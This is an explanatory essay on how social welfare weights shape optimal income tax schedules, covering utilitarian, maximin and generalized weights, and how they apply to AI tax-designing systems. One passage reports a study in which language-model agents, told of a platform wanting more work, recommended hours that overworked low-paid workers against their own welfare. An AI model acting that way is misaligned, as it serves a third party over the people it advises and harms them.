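# Choosing the social welfare weights of an AI system that designs taxes and transfers

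## What a welfare weight is and how a tax designer uses it

In the economics of taxation, a welfare weight is the value an objective places on one more dollar for a given person, relative to a dollar for someone else. Economists use these weights to judge taxes and transfers because nearly every change in a tax code takes from some people and gives to others, and adding up the result requires deciding how much each gain and loss counts. In the early 2020s, computer scientists began to build AI tax designers, which are learning systems that search for the tax and transfer rules that score highest on a given objective. Somebody has to supply the welfare weights in that objective.

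### Two earners and one reform

Suppose a cleaner earns 20,000 dollars a year and a surgeon earns 200,000. Income above 100,000 is taxed at 40 percent, so the surgeon pays 40,000, which funds roads and courts, and keeps 160,000. The cleaner pays nothing and keeps all 20,000. A reform then raises the rate to 41 percent and gives the extra revenue to the cleaner. The surgeon would pay 1,000 more if she worked as much as before, but she sees slightly fewer patients because she keeps a little less of what she earns from each one. Her income before tax falls by 500, so the tax office loses about 200 in revenue and the cleaner gets about 800.

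Someone who gives both people the same weight rejects this reform, since the surgeon loses 1,000 and the cleaner gains only 800. Someone who thinks a dollar to the cleaner matters twice as much as a dollar to the surgeon approves it, because 800 counted double is 1,600. The reform breaks even when the cleaner's weight is 1.25 times the surgeon's. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 5 and 4 lead to the same decision as weights of 1.25 and 1.

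Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, turn this sum into a general test for small reforms that leave the government's budget balanced. The tax designer multiplies each person's gain or loss in dollars by that person's weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the reform is desirable. A tax system is optimal, at least locally, when no such reform passes the test.

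The surgeon ends up with about 1,300 less (1,000 in extra tax and 300 in take-home pay that she no longer earns), but the test counts only the 1,000 as a loss. It leaves out the 300 because she chose to give it up. Before the reform, she was already working up to the point where the last bit of pay was barely worth the effort, so the free time she gained is worth about as much to her as the 300.

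The size of the leak depends on the marginal tax rate and the elasticity of income. The marginal tax rate is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person loses to higher taxes or lower benefits. For the surgeon, it starts at 40 percent. It can also be high for poor people. Piketty and Saez (2012) point out in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation* that traditional cash welfare pays the most to people with no earnings and shrinks quickly as they start to earn, which works like a heavy tax on low wages. The elasticity of income is the percentage rise in a person's income when the share she keeps after tax rises by one percent. The surgeon's share falls from 60 cents to 59, a drop of about 1.7 percent, and her income falls by 0.25 percent, so her elasticity is 0.15. If her elasticity were zero, she would not react, and the cleaner would get the full 1,000.

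The leak grows as the tax rate rises. At a rate of 60 percent, if the surgeon still earned 200,000 and had the same elasticity, one more point of tax would lose 450 in revenue instead of 200, and only 550 would reach the cleaner. The weight ratio needed to justify it would rise from 1.25 to about 1.8. So a tax designer who approves transfers at first will stop at some tax rate, and that rate depends on the weights.

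### Where the weights come from

In the standard theory, weights come from utility, a number for how well off a person is. *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (Mirrlees, 1971) founded the modern field with a model in which utility rises with what a person consumes and falls with the time they spend working. A social welfare function turns everyone's situation into one number so that a government can rank policies. The simplest is the utilitarian objective, which adds up everyone's utility and counts each person equally.

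Counting people equally is not the same as counting dollars equally. Eight hundred dollars changes more in the life of someone who lives on 20,000 than in the life of someone who lives on 160,000, and a utilitarian who believes this will put a higher weight on the cleaner's dollar without favouring the cleaner as a person. A common way to write the belief down is the utility function

u = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) − cost of work,

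where c is what the person has to spend and η (eta) is a number that somebody has to pick. (When η is 1 the first term becomes the logarithm of c.) Under this function the value of one more dollar is c^(−η). With η at 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone; with η at 1 it is worth half as much to a person who has twice as much to spend.

Here η is inequality aversion, the parameter that sets how fast welfare weights fall as people become better off. The surgeon has eight times as much to spend as the cleaner, so a dollar to him is worth 8^(−η) times as much as a dollar to her. The table shows how much of each 1,000 that the reform costs the surgeon has to reach the cleaner for the reform to pass the welfare test.

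| Objective | Value of the cleaner's dollar, with the surgeon's at 1 | Least the cleaner must receive out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, η = 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Utilitarian, η = 0.5 | 2.8 | 354 |
| Utilitarian, η = 1 | 8 | 125 |
| Utilitarian, η = 2 | 64 | 16 |
| Maximin | the surgeon's dollar counts for nothing | anything above 0 |

The last row is the maximin objective, which depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. It is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who holds it will accept a reform that takes $1,000 from the surgeon and gives the cleaner $1, as long as the cleaner remains the worse off of the two.

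With a leak of 200, any η above about 0.11 justifies the reform, so almost everyone who cares about inequality at all will agree on this case. Disagreements start when the leak is large. If only 300 of the 1,000 arrives, the transfer is worth making at an η of 1 but not at 0.5.

The parameter η can combine two different claims. One is factual, about how much less a rich person gains from an extra dollar than a poor person does. The other is moral, about how much priority worse-off people deserve even after accounting for that difference. Mirrlees kept the two separate by applying a further function to each person's utility before adding them up, so that a government could give extra weight to low utilities. Many applied papers use one parameter for both, or give it another name. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a simulation in which language models play the workers, uses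 the same utility function but calls η risk aversion, which is a third concept. A tax designer who takes η from a study of how people gamble has made a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

The Pareto principle requires much less than any of these objectives. It holds that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. It doesn't settle the case of the 41 percent rate, since the surgeon loses, or of the opposite reform, since the cleaner loses. But suppose the rate stood at 80 percent and the surgeon still earned 200,000. One more point of tax would then raise 1,000 and lose 1,200. Cutting the rate by a point would leave her 1,000 better off and bring in about 200 more in tax, which could go to the cleaner. Approving that reform requires only that nobody's weight is negative. Saez and Stantcheva show that, with non-negative weights, a tax system cannot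 be optimal under their test if some small reform could improve it for everyone.

### What the state cannot see

A government that knew everyone's earning power could avoid the leak by charging able people a fixed sum and paying less able people a fixed sum. The surgeon cuts back because her tax depends on what she earns. If it depended on what she *could* earn, she would owe the same whether she worked or not, so the tax would give her no reason to see fewer patients.

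No government knows this. It observes income, which depends on both ability and effort. The cleaner earns 20,000 dollars by working 2,000 hours at 10 dollars an hour. A consultant who works 200 hours at 100 dollars an hour earns the same amount, so an income tax has to treat them alike. Mirrlees considered other clues to earning power, such as IQ scores, degrees and addresses, and concluded that income is the natural indicator and probably the most reliable one. He inferred that a tax that made an extra dollar equally valuable to everybody would remove all reason to do unpleasant work.

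In his model, each person has a skill level n and works for a time y, which produces n times y of labour. The government does not observe n or y separately. It sets one schedule of how much a person may consume after tax for each amount of labour supplied, and each person then chooses the working time they prefer under it. The government wants the schedule that gives the highest social welfare, subject to the economy being able to produce what people consume. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation*, a later paper, attributes the whole difficulty to the condition that people choose their own labour supply. Without that condition, the government could reach the ideal distribution directly.

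Without the leak, if nobody ever changed how much they worked, a utilitarian with any η above zero, however small, would keep moving money until the cleaner and the surgeon had the same amount. In slides that share their paper's title, Saez and Stantcheva (2014) list this among the standing criticisms of utilitarianism. In the standard theory, then, the weights alone would lead a utilitarian to full equality, and only changes in how much people work prevent it.

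Mirrlees assumed that nobody can emigrate, that the tax costs nothing to run, and that the government measures incomes without error. He was uneasy about the first assumption, since he thought the threat of emigration did much to limit progressive taxation outside the United States. He also assumed that everyone has the same tastes. *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness* (2018), a review of the field, describes the classical setting as one where people differ in wages but not in preferences. This matters for the weights because a low income then always means low earning power. If tastes differ, the consultant who works 200 hours a year may simply like free time, and it is no longer obvious that a dollar to him should count for as much as a dollar to the cleaner.

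### A planner trained on a score

An AI tax designer works on this problem by trial and error in a simulated economy. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at the software company Salesforce, in which the workers are small learning programs. Each has a skill level, chooses how to work, and collects a reward that rises with its income after tax and falls with its labour. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rates at the start of every simulated year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. Like Mirrlees's government, the planner cannot observe skill. Its reward is the change in a social welfare score. The workers first train under random tax rates until they can respond sensibly to almost any schedule, and then the planner begins adjusting the rates to raise the score. The planner does not need to be given an elasticity,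 because if workers cut back under a high rate, the score falls and the planner moves away from that rate.

The score is the one part of this arrangement that training cannot supply. Zheng and colleagues count it as an advantage that the designer is "free to choose any policy objective", and researchers have chosen different ones. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes one simulated government trained on three scores: growth in national output, low inequality, and a mixture of the two. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) rewards its government for output multiplied by the inverse of the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that claims about one tax schedule beating another depend on the social welfare function behind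 them and on the simulation including every way workers can respond.

A score implies welfare weights even when its formula doesn't state any. A popular example is equality times productivity, which multiplies one minus a normalized Gini index by total income. For the cleaner and the surgeon, with both parts calculated from disposable income, the normalized Gini index is 0.78 and the total is 180,000, so the score is 40,000. That is exactly twice the cleaner's income, and for any two people the score is twice the poorer person's income. In a population of two, the score therefore gives zero weight to the richer person's dollar, just as maximin does, although it looks like an even-handed compromise between equality and productivity.

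Training on a score also requires more than the reform test does. Saez and Stantcheva's test evaluates small changes to an existing tax system, and they concede that it cannot rank two very different systems that both pass. A planner that searches across such systems has to compare them all, so its designer needs a complete social welfare function, and the designer's choice of function determines the weights.

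### What weights do, what people want, and who may decide

Three questions about weights are easily confused: what a given set of weights does to taxes, what people want the weights to be, and what the weights should be. Each calls for different evidence. Theory and simulation answer the first. For example, the 41 percent rate passes if the ratio of weights is above 1.25, and even a person who hates the reform can check that arithmetic. Surveys, experiments and votes provide evidence on the second. Piketty and Saez similarly distinguish theories of justice, which are about how weights should be set, from the study of how people actually form their views on redistribution.

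Neither calculation nor polling settles who may choose the weights. If a survey found that most people would count the cleaner's dollar three times, it would still be unclear whether a finance ministry has to follow the survey or whether a parliament may overrule it. Optimal tax theory mostly leaves this question aside. Saez and Stantcheva do so openly, taking society's preferences as given without analysing how a political process could produce them. An economist writing a paper can leave the question aside because a government still has to read the paper and act on it. With an AI tax designer, the person who writes the score has a much more direct influence on tax rates. Zheng and colleagues say that their own system is not ready for real policy, but they worry that someone could manipulate a larger successor to increase inequality and then hide that choice behind the AI system's results.

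## How the optimal tax schedule changes from utilitarian to maximin objectives

The calculation that decided the surgeon's case can also show whether the marginal income tax rate at any given level of income should be a little higher. *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates* (Saez, 2001) derives the whole optimal schedule this way, by raising the rate over a narrow band of income and adding up the effects.

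### One narrow band of income

Suppose 10 people in a small country earn between 60,000 and 61,000 dollars, where the marginal rate is 40 percent, and 400 people earn more than 61,000. The government raises the rate in that band to 41 percent and leaves the other rates alone.

Each of the 400 people above the band pays 10 dollars more, one percent of the 1,000 dollars they earn inside it. That brings in 4,000 dollars, not counting the few extra dollars that each of the ten people in the band pays. The rate on the 400 people's last dollar hasn't changed, so they have no new reason to work less.

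Those 400 people also lose 4,000 dollars. How much this loss matters depends on G, the average welfare weight of everyone who earns more than the band. The weights average 1 across the whole population, so a dollar that the government shares equally among everyone is worth 1. If G is 0.5, the loss of 4,000 dollars counts as 2,000.

The ten people in the band now keep 59 cents of an extra dollar instead of 60. With an elasticity of 0.25, each of them earns 250 dollars less. The tax office used to take 40 percent of that money, so it loses 1,000 dollars in total.

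The reform gains 4,000 and loses 2,000 and 1,000, so it passes the test with a net gain of 1,000. As the rate rises, the revenue lost inside the band grows from 1,000, reaching 2,000 at a rate of 57.1 percent. The net gain is then zero, so the designer stops raising the rate.

The same steps work at any income z. Let H(z) be the share of people who earn less than z, and let h(z) be the density at z, meaning the share of people per dollar of income there. Write T' for the marginal rate and e for the elasticity. The reform breaks even when

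(1 − G) × (1 − H) = T' / (1 − T') × e × z × h.

The left side is the money from everyone above the band, minus what its loss costs them in welfare. The right side is the tax lost on earnings in the band. If a(z) stands for z × h(z) / (1 − H(z)), solving for the rate gives

T'(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z)).

Saez and Stantcheva use the formula in this form, including for weights that do not come from utility. The number a is the income inside the band relative to the number of people above it, which in the example is 60,000 × 0.01 / 400, or 1.5. Where a is high, raising the rate discourages a lot of earning and collects from few people, so the best rate is low.

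The objective enters the formula only through G. But G, a and e all depend on the tax schedule, because taxes change what people earn and how well off they are. The designer therefore has to look for a schedule that satisfies the formula after people have adjusted to it, rather than apply the formula to today's incomes.

### The rate on top incomes

At high incomes, *a* approaches a constant. In American tax returns from 1992 and 1993, Saez found that people earning more than a given threshold had an average income of about twice that threshold, for thresholds from 150,000 dollars to 30 million. A constant ratio is characteristic of a Pareto distribution, and a ratio of two means that *a* is 2. If the ratio is three, *a* is 1.5 and there is more income far out in the tail.

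With a = 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25, the optimal top tax rate is 72.7 percent if top earners have a welfare weight of 0, 57.1 percent if their weight is 0.5, and zero if their weight is 1. At a weight of 1, moving a dollar from top earners to the average person doesn't raise social welfare, so any loss from people responding to the tax is a reason not to do it.

A rate of 57.1 percent also results if top earners get zero welfare weight and the elasticity is 0.5, so two people can agree on a top rate while disagreeing about both fairness and behaviour. Saez reports elasticity estimates for high earners from near zero to above 1, but thinks a long-run elasticity above 0.5 is unlikely.

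The band calculation also assumed that people who lose money don't work more to make up for it. Some do, which raises the best rate. With an a of 2, a top weight of zero and an elasticity of 0.5 when the government compensates people for the tax rise, Saez's top rate is 50 percent if losing money has no effect on work. It rises to 67 percent if the effect is strong enough that an uncompensated tax rise leaves earnings unchanged. Both rates include all taxes on an extra dollar of earnings, so a country with a sales tax should set its income tax rate below them.

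The tax rate on the highest income should be zero, since nobody above the highest earner would pay the extra tax. Economists long treated this result as settling the question of top rates, but it applies to almost no one. If the second-highest earner makes half as much as the highest, the ratio is still two at the second-highest income.

### What maximin does to the schedule

Under the maximin objective, all the weight goes to the worst-off person. In Mirrlees's model, that is someone with no earnings who lives on the basic grant, the payment the schedule gives to a person with zero income. G is then 0 at every positive income, and the formula simplifies to T' = 1 / (1 + a × e). This rate raises the most revenue from each band. A maximin designer wants as much revenue as possible because the government pays for roads and courts and puts the rest into the grant.

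When the cleaner and the surgeon were the only two people, maximin put all the weight on the cleaner. If a third person who cannot work joins them, the cleaner's weight drops to zero, the same as the surgeon's.

If a utilitarian designer thinks an extra dollar matters less to richer people, G falls with income. It is close to 1 at low incomes, where "everyone above" is nearly the whole population, and close to 0 at the top. The table assumes an elasticity of 0.25 and uses made-up values for G and a. The values of a follow the pattern in Saez's American data, where a is very low at small incomes, peaks around $80,000 and then declines to about 2 at $200,000.

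| Income | a | G for the utilitarian | Utilitarian rate | Maximin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.85 | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Middle | 2.5 | 0.5 | 44.4% | 61.5% |
| Top | 2 | 0.05 | 65.5% | 66.7% |

The utilitarian and maximin schedules are both U-shaped. Rates are high at the bottom because the government takes the grant back as people start to earn. Raising the marginal rate by one percentage point in a low band collects money from almost everyone and discourages only a few people with small earnings. Maximin therefore puts its highest marginal rates on the working poor, though it is generous to people who earn nothing. At the top, rates under the two objectives differ by about one percentage point.

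### What the simulations found

Mirrlees computed the first numerical schedules in 1971. By Saez's summary, the tax rates were around 20 to 30 percent and fell slightly as income rose. Mirrlees admitted that he had expected a utilitarian analysis to support high rates. In his main case, a person with no earnings gets 0.03 units of consumption, while a government that could see everyone's skill would give everyone 0.19. A more egalitarian objective raised the 0.03 to only 0.04 or 0.05 in similar cases. Rates were high when he made skills far more unequal than he thought realistic, and in that case 27 percent of the population did not work.

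Saez traces Mirrlees's low tax rates to two assumptions. Mirrlees's utility function implied that people respond strongly to taxes, with an elasticity of about 1 near the bottom and 0.5 near the top. His skill distribution also had too thin a tail, so the Pareto parameter *a* rose with income, which lowered the optimal rates.

Economists revised the behavioural assumption first. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* used estimates of labour supply to calculate an elasticity of substitution between leisure and goods of around one half. If the elasticity were zero, the best marginal rate would be 100 percent, as the formula also gives when e is 0 and G is below 1. Matti Tuomala's 1990 simulations, which Saez also summarises, assumed weaker responses than Mirrlees had. This raised the rate at the bottom to about 60 percent, but the rate still fell to about 25 percent for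 the top one percent because the simulations kept the thin tail.

Diamond (1998, *Optimal Income Taxation*) derived conditions under which marginal tax rates fall through the middle of the distribution and rise again at high incomes. He assumed that workers' utility is linear in consumption but that the government still cares about inequality between them. His table of top rates is hard to compare with later ones because it uses the tail of the skill distribution, not the income distribution, and Saez says that Diamond also confused a with 1 + a when choosing his examples. Dahan and Strawczynski (2000, *Optimal Income Taxation*) replaced linear utility of consumption with logarithmic utility and found that rates fell at high incomes.

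Saez then chose the skill distribution so that his model reproduced the actual American earnings of 1992. With this change the rates were U-shaped under both kinds of utility, including the logarithm, so the rise at the top does not depend on linear utility. These are his results for people who don't work more when they lose money, with the government spending a quarter of output on other things:

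| | Utilitarian, elasticity 0.25 | Maximin, elasticity 0.25 | Utilitarian, elasticity 0.5 | Maximin, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average marginal rate | 51% | 68% | 38% | 52% |
| Rate on the highest incomes | 68% | 68% | 51% | 51% |
| Basic grant, as a share of average income | 33% | 55% | 21% | 42% |

Switching from the utilitarian to the maximin objective raises the average rate by 14 to 17 percentage points, about as much as halving the elasticity. A utilitarian designer who believes the elasticity is 0.25 and a maximin designer who believes it is 0.5 would therefore choose almost the same average rate. The maximin designer would still provide a larger grant, 42 percent of average income compared with 33 percent, because the maximin schedule has relatively higher rates at low incomes, where nearly everyone pays them.

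Both the shape and the level of the tax schedule matter to the poorest. If the elasticity were 0.25 and a maximin government had to use one flat rate, the rate would rise to 80 percent and the grant would buy 8 percent less.

Simulations like these can show the trade-offs in choosing an objective, but not whether those trade-offs are worth making. Maximin, for example, raises the grant from 33 to 55 percent of average income, but most workers then face much higher rates. The estimates also depend heavily on the assumed behaviour, as the gap between Mirrlees's rates and Saez's shows.

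### How much depends on the curvature of utility

Saez's utilitarian figures assume that utility rises with the logarithm of disposable income, which corresponds to an inequality aversion (η) of 1. Utilitarianism doesn't require this assumption. If utility is linear in money (an η of 0), G is 1 and the formula gives a marginal rate of zero at every income. The government would pay for roads and courts by charging everyone the same amount, if they could all afford it, and would redistribute nothing.

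A little curvature changes this substantially. Suppose top earners have 20 times as much to spend as a person whose weight is 1, with a still at 1.5 and the elasticity still at 0.25.

| η | Weight of top earners | Optimal top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 58.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 67.4% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 71.7% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 72.7% |

Most of the change occurs at values of η below 0.5. A designer with a logarithmic objective already chooses nearly the same top tax rate as a maximin designer, and their schedules differ mainly in the rates for everyone else.

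A tax designer cannot measure η by watching how people work. A worker who maximises her consumption minus her cost of work makes the same choices as one who maximises the logarithm of that amount, because the logarithm rises with the amount. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, uses two versions of each person's utility, one in dollars and one that allows utilitarian comparisons between people, and both lead to the same choice of income. Saez and Stantcheva describe utility as a representation of the individual "as viewed by the Planner". So a designer who knew every elasticity exactly could still defend a top rate of zero or of 72 percent, depending on the curvature η it assumed.

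It is partly a fact that a dollar matters less to the rich. If a woman inherits 100,000 dollars and then works less, that is some evidence that money matters less to her than it did before. But comparing how much a dollar matters to the surgeon and to the cleaner requires a common scale for two people's lives, and we can't get that scale from their choices. Economists can use other evidence, such as how satisfied people at different incomes say they are, but someone then has to decide that a point of reported satisfaction means the same in both lives. So even the part of η that looks factual depends on a value judgment.

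### When people do not choose their own income

In the band example, each of the ten people took home 150 dollars less because they earned less. The sum left out this loss, as it did the surgeon's lost take-home pay. Leaving out these losses is correct only if people choose their income and choose it well. Saez and Stantcheva add that one person's work must not directly harm or help others, and that the objective must respect people's own choices.

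Mirrlees's model describes an economy in which anyone who chooses to work can find a job, and he did not want his conclusion that almost everyone should work applied where jobs are scarce.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, study a newer way for the assumption to fail. A gig worker may let an AI agent pick her shifts, and the agent may misjudge how tired she gets, or also serve the platform that supplies it. If it makes her work more than she would want, a tax rise that cuts her hours does her some good, and the designer should count this. If it makes her work too little, the same cut does additional harm. They call the missing term the execution wedge. In the notation used here, their condition for the optimal rate is

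T' = (1 − G − a × e × χ) / (1 − G + a × e),

where χ (chi) is the social value of raising the worker's earnings by one more dollar, over and above the tax it brings in. When people choose well, χ is zero and the usual formula comes back. With G at 0.5, a at 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25, the rate is 57.1 percent. If each extra dollar of earnings does 10 cents of harm through overwork, it rises to 61.4 percent. If each extra dollar does 10 cents of good, it falls to 52.9 percent.

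Tax records do not reveal χ. Zhang and colleagues construct two economies with the same preferences, abilities and taxes, and the same observed incomes and elasticity. Agents follow different rules in the two economies, and the same small tax reform affects welfare differently in each. In a second construction, even the welfare weights match. A tax designer that learned only from tax data would miss this difference, no matter how much data it had.

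Zhang and colleagues also ran 4,500 trials in which five language models recommended weekly hours, between 5 and 70, for workers at five wage levels under three tax rates. Each option came with a score for the worker's welfare. When the models were instructed to serve the worker, all 450 of their recommendations were the highest-scoring option. The prompts in other trials also described a platform that wanted more work done. Claude still chose the highest-scoring option in 711 of 720 of these trials. GPT-mini recommended more hours than that option 196 times and fewer 11 times, and the extra hours fell mostly on the lowest-paid workers. GLM more often recommended too few hours, mainly to the best-paid workers.

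The models made these recommendations in an artificial task, and no real worker acted on them. The near-perfect results also depended on the models seeing the score. In a separate test, the models found the best option in 26 of 90 answers when they had to calculate the score from a formula, and in 3 of 89 when they had only the raw facts about pay and fatigue. An agent advising real workers would not have a score, so it could choose badly for them even without a conflict of interest.

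If the workers whom agents push into overwork are the lowest paid, the corrected formula gives higher marginal rates on low incomes, so the tax falls on the people it is meant to protect. Zhang and colleagues note that a right to override the agent, or limits on what platforms may do, would address the problem more directly.

Overwork would also change the maximin schedule, which depends on the person with no earnings being the worst off. This is true in Mirrlees's model because anyone with a job could quit and live on the grant. But someone whose agent has put her on 70 hours a week at a low wage may be worse off than a person on the grant. If she is, some of the weight belongs to her, G is no longer 0 at every positive income, and the revenue-maximizing rates are no longer optimal under maximin.

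## Weights that express fairness directly, and whether they are consistent

Utilitarian and maximin designers both base their weights on how well off people are. Most arguments about taxes use other grounds too. Someone may say that a surgeon earned her money, or that a man who could work should not live on benefits, and neither claim is about how much a dollar would improve someone's life. The theory that Saez and Stantcheva published in 2016 lets a designer include such views directly in the weights.

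These generalized welfare weights can depend on what a person earns and spends, and on facts that don't enter her utility, such as her parents' income. They can also leave out things that do enter it, such as a taste for leisure. The designer states no social welfare function and judges small reforms with the same weighted sum as before. The formula for the best marginal rate still applies, with G now the average of the stated weights.

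### Tax already paid

Saez and Stantcheva argue that even if taxes did not discourage work, many people would reject the full equality that utilitarianism would then recommend, because they think it unfair to confiscate whole incomes. They also object that utilitarianism gives more money to people who get more pleasure from spending it.

Libertarian weights rise with the tax a person has paid. On this view, people are entitled to what they earn, so they become more deserving as the state takes more of it. The surgeon pays 40,000 dollars and the cleaner pays nothing, so the surgeon's dollar counts for more than the cleaner's. The 41 percent reform therefore fails even if none of the money is lost. The weights are equal only when everyone pays the same amount. The best marginal rate is therefore zero at every income, and the state has to pay for roads and courts with a fixed charge per person.

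A designer can also mix the two views by making a person's weight fall as her spending minus k times her tax rises. With fixed incomes, the best marginal rate is then 1 / (1 + k) for everyone, which is the utilitarian's 100 percent at k = 0 and 50 percent at k = 1. Suppose the cleaner and the surgeon are the only two people, k is 1, and there are no roads to pay for. They pay 10,000 and 100,000 in tax, and each gets 55,000 back. The cleaner then has 65,000 to spend and a net tax of minus 45,000, while the surgeon has 155,000 to spend and a net tax of 45,000. Spending minus net tax is 110,000 for both, so their weights are equal and no further transfer would help.

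### Luck

Some people would tax the part of income that comes from luck and leave alone the part that comes from effort. Saez and Stantcheva express this with a weight of 1 for anyone whose tax is at least her luck income minus the average luck income, and 0 for everyone else. If the state could observe luck income, it would share it all equally and not tax income from effort. Saez and Stantcheva count medical bills as bad luck of this kind, and think this is why rich countries insure everyone against them.

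When the state sees only total income, as is usually the case, the theory can give two answers for the same country. Under low taxes, people work hard, so luck makes up a small share of income and low taxes seem fair. Under high taxes, people work less, so luck makes up a larger share and high taxes seem fair. Both systems can pass the test, and the test cannot rank them even when the low-tax one is better for everyone.

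### Height

Tall people earn more on average, and people can't change their height to avoid a tax. A utilitarian should therefore tax a tall person more than a short person with the same income. Greg Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl worked out such a tax in 2010 as a criticism of utilitarianism.

Saez and Stantcheva's remedy puts all the weight on whichever group pays the higher rate. But when both groups pay the same rate, everyone has the same weight, and the utilitarian reasons for taxing the groups differently apply again. So they also let the weights depend on the reform. If a reform would introduce unequal rates, all the weight goes to the group that would pay more.

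Under this rule the state can tax one group more heavily than another only if the more heavily taxed group is better off than it would be under a uniform rate. Suppose tall people have an elasticity of 0.25 and short people an elasticity of 1, and the two groups would earn the same without taxes. If a uniform rate of 40 percent raises enough revenue, both groups pay 40 percent. If the state would need a uniform rate of 60 percent, it instead cuts the rate on short people to 50 percent, where revenue from them peaks. The extra revenue lets the rate on tall people fall to about 58 percent, so both groups pay less than 60 percent. A utilitarian would tax the two groups at different rates in both cases.

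### Poverty, parents and the choice not to work

Poverty weights are 1 for anyone who spends less than the poverty line and 0 for everyone else. Above the line, the designer sets the rates that raise the most revenue, as under maximin. Rates below the line are also high. If 20 percent of people are poor, G is 0.56 at the 10th percentile of income. With an *a* of 0.3 and an elasticity of 0.25, the marginal rate there is 86 percent.

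John Roemer's version of equality of opportunity holds that people should not gain or lose from the family they were born into. Someone from a poor family who earns 200,000 dollars has overcome more than someone from a rich family who earns the same. Saez and Stantcheva give everyone from a disadvantaged family the same weight and everyone else a weight of zero. Taxes can depend only on income, so G becomes the share of people from disadvantaged families among those above a given income, divided by their share of the whole population.

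They estimated these shares from records of Americans born in 1980 and 1981, and counted people as disadvantaged if their parents' income was below the median. Such people make up 17 percent of those above the 99th percentile, so G is 0.34 there. For a utilitarian with an η of 1 it is 0.08. These are the marginal rates with an elasticity of 0.5:

| Income percentile | Equality of opportunity | Utilitarian, η = 1 |
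|---|---|---|
| 25th | 53% | 67% |
| 50th | 45% | 58% |
| 75th | 40% | 51% |
| 90th | 34% | 42% |
| 99th | 46% | 54% |
| 99.9th | 47% | 56% |

A country where fewer poor children reached the top would have higher top rates.

Weights can also depend on what people would have done without taxes and transfers. Saez and Stantcheva give no weight to "free loaders", people who are out of work but would have a job if there were no transfers. People who would not work even then keep their usual weight. Suppose 80 people in 100 work, 10 could not work in any case, and 10 have stopped because of the transfers. An extra dollar has a weight of 1 for a worker and 3 for a non-worker, and the elasticity is 0.25. If nothing else changes with the tax, the best flat rate is 53 percent when all 20 non-workers count and 27 percent when the 10 who stopped working get no weight.

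A high elasticity lowers this rate in two ways. The tax loses more revenue, and more of the people out of work have a welfare weight of zero. If enough of them have zero weight, the best marginal rate on the first dollars of earnings is negative, meaning a wage subsidy. The designer also needs to know how many people would work in a world without transfers, which nobody can observe.

### Sher's cycle

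Sher asks whether any consistent ranking of tax systems agrees with such weights. The ranking must meet two conditions. If a gradual change has a positive weighted sum at the start, a small enough step in that direction must lead to a higher-ranked system. If the weighted sum is zero at every point along a gradual change, the systems at the two ends must rank equal. Sher compares only systems that raise the same revenue. The ranking may leave some pairs unranked, but it cannot contain cycles.

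His example is easier to follow in dollars. Equal numbers of people live on the East Coast, on the West Coast and in the interior, and nobody can move. Without a tax on earnings, each person would earn 100,000 dollars, with effort that costs her the equivalent of 50,000. Earnings fall in proportion to the marginal rate, so at 60 percent each person earns 40,000. Suppose everyone also has 20,000 of untaxed income to live on, which changes nothing else. The state can tax each region differently, and it starts with one of two systems:

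| | East | Interior | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | fixed tax of 50,000 | 100% rate, so nobody works or pays | fixed tax of 25,000 |
| System B | 100% rate, so nobody works or pays | fixed tax of 50,000 | fixed tax of 25,000 |

Everyone is equally well off under A and B. Under A, an Easterner earns 100,000, pays 50,000 in tax and puts in effort worth 50,000, so working gains her nothing. Under B she stays at home. The state can also move from A to B gradually, keeping revenue the same and making nobody better or worse off at any point. At one point, for example, Easterners face a rate of 60 percent plus a fixed charge of 8,000 and pay 32,000 in all, while people in the interior face 80 percent plus 2,000 and pay 18,000. A and B must therefore rank equal whatever the weights are.

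Now the state takes one dollar from each Easterner and gives it to a Westerner. Under libertarian weights this is bad in system A, where the Easterner pays 50,000 and the Westerner 25,000, but good in system B, where the Easterner pays nothing. Call the resulting systems A′ and B′. Each person is as well off in A′ as in B′, just as in A and B, so A′ and B′ rank equal. Then A beats A′, A′ ties with B′, B′ beats B, and B ties with A, so A ranks above itself.

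Utilitarian weights produce no circle here. The Easterner is as well off under A as under B, so her dollar has the same weight in both, and the transfer is either good in both or bad in both.

Sher's general theorem covers taxes that depend only on income, with people who differ in earning ability. A consistent ranking exists if and only if each person's weight depends only on how well off she is in dollars (her spending minus the cost of her effort). He calls such weights structurally utilitarian. Weights may differ between people, but one person's weight may not also depend on her income or tax. For all other weights, he describes a cycle in which T0 beats T1, T1 beats T2 and T2 beats T0. The cycles in his proofs, however, have four tax systems, with two strict steps and two ties, as in the example.

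The proof assumes that people who lose money don't work more to make up for it, and Sher expects a similar result without that assumption. Sher's paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in November 2024 with the same conclusion. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet had raised the objection briefly in their 2018 review, *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*. They wrote that weighting tax changes directly can fit consistent preferences that respect the Pareto principle only if the weights come from a social welfare function.

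### Which weights pass

Libertarian weights become inconsistent once people change how much they work. Sher shows that they are consistent when incomes are fixed, because tax is then the only thing that changes how well off a person is. The 50 percent rate for the cleaner and the surgeon avoids this inconsistency for the same reason.

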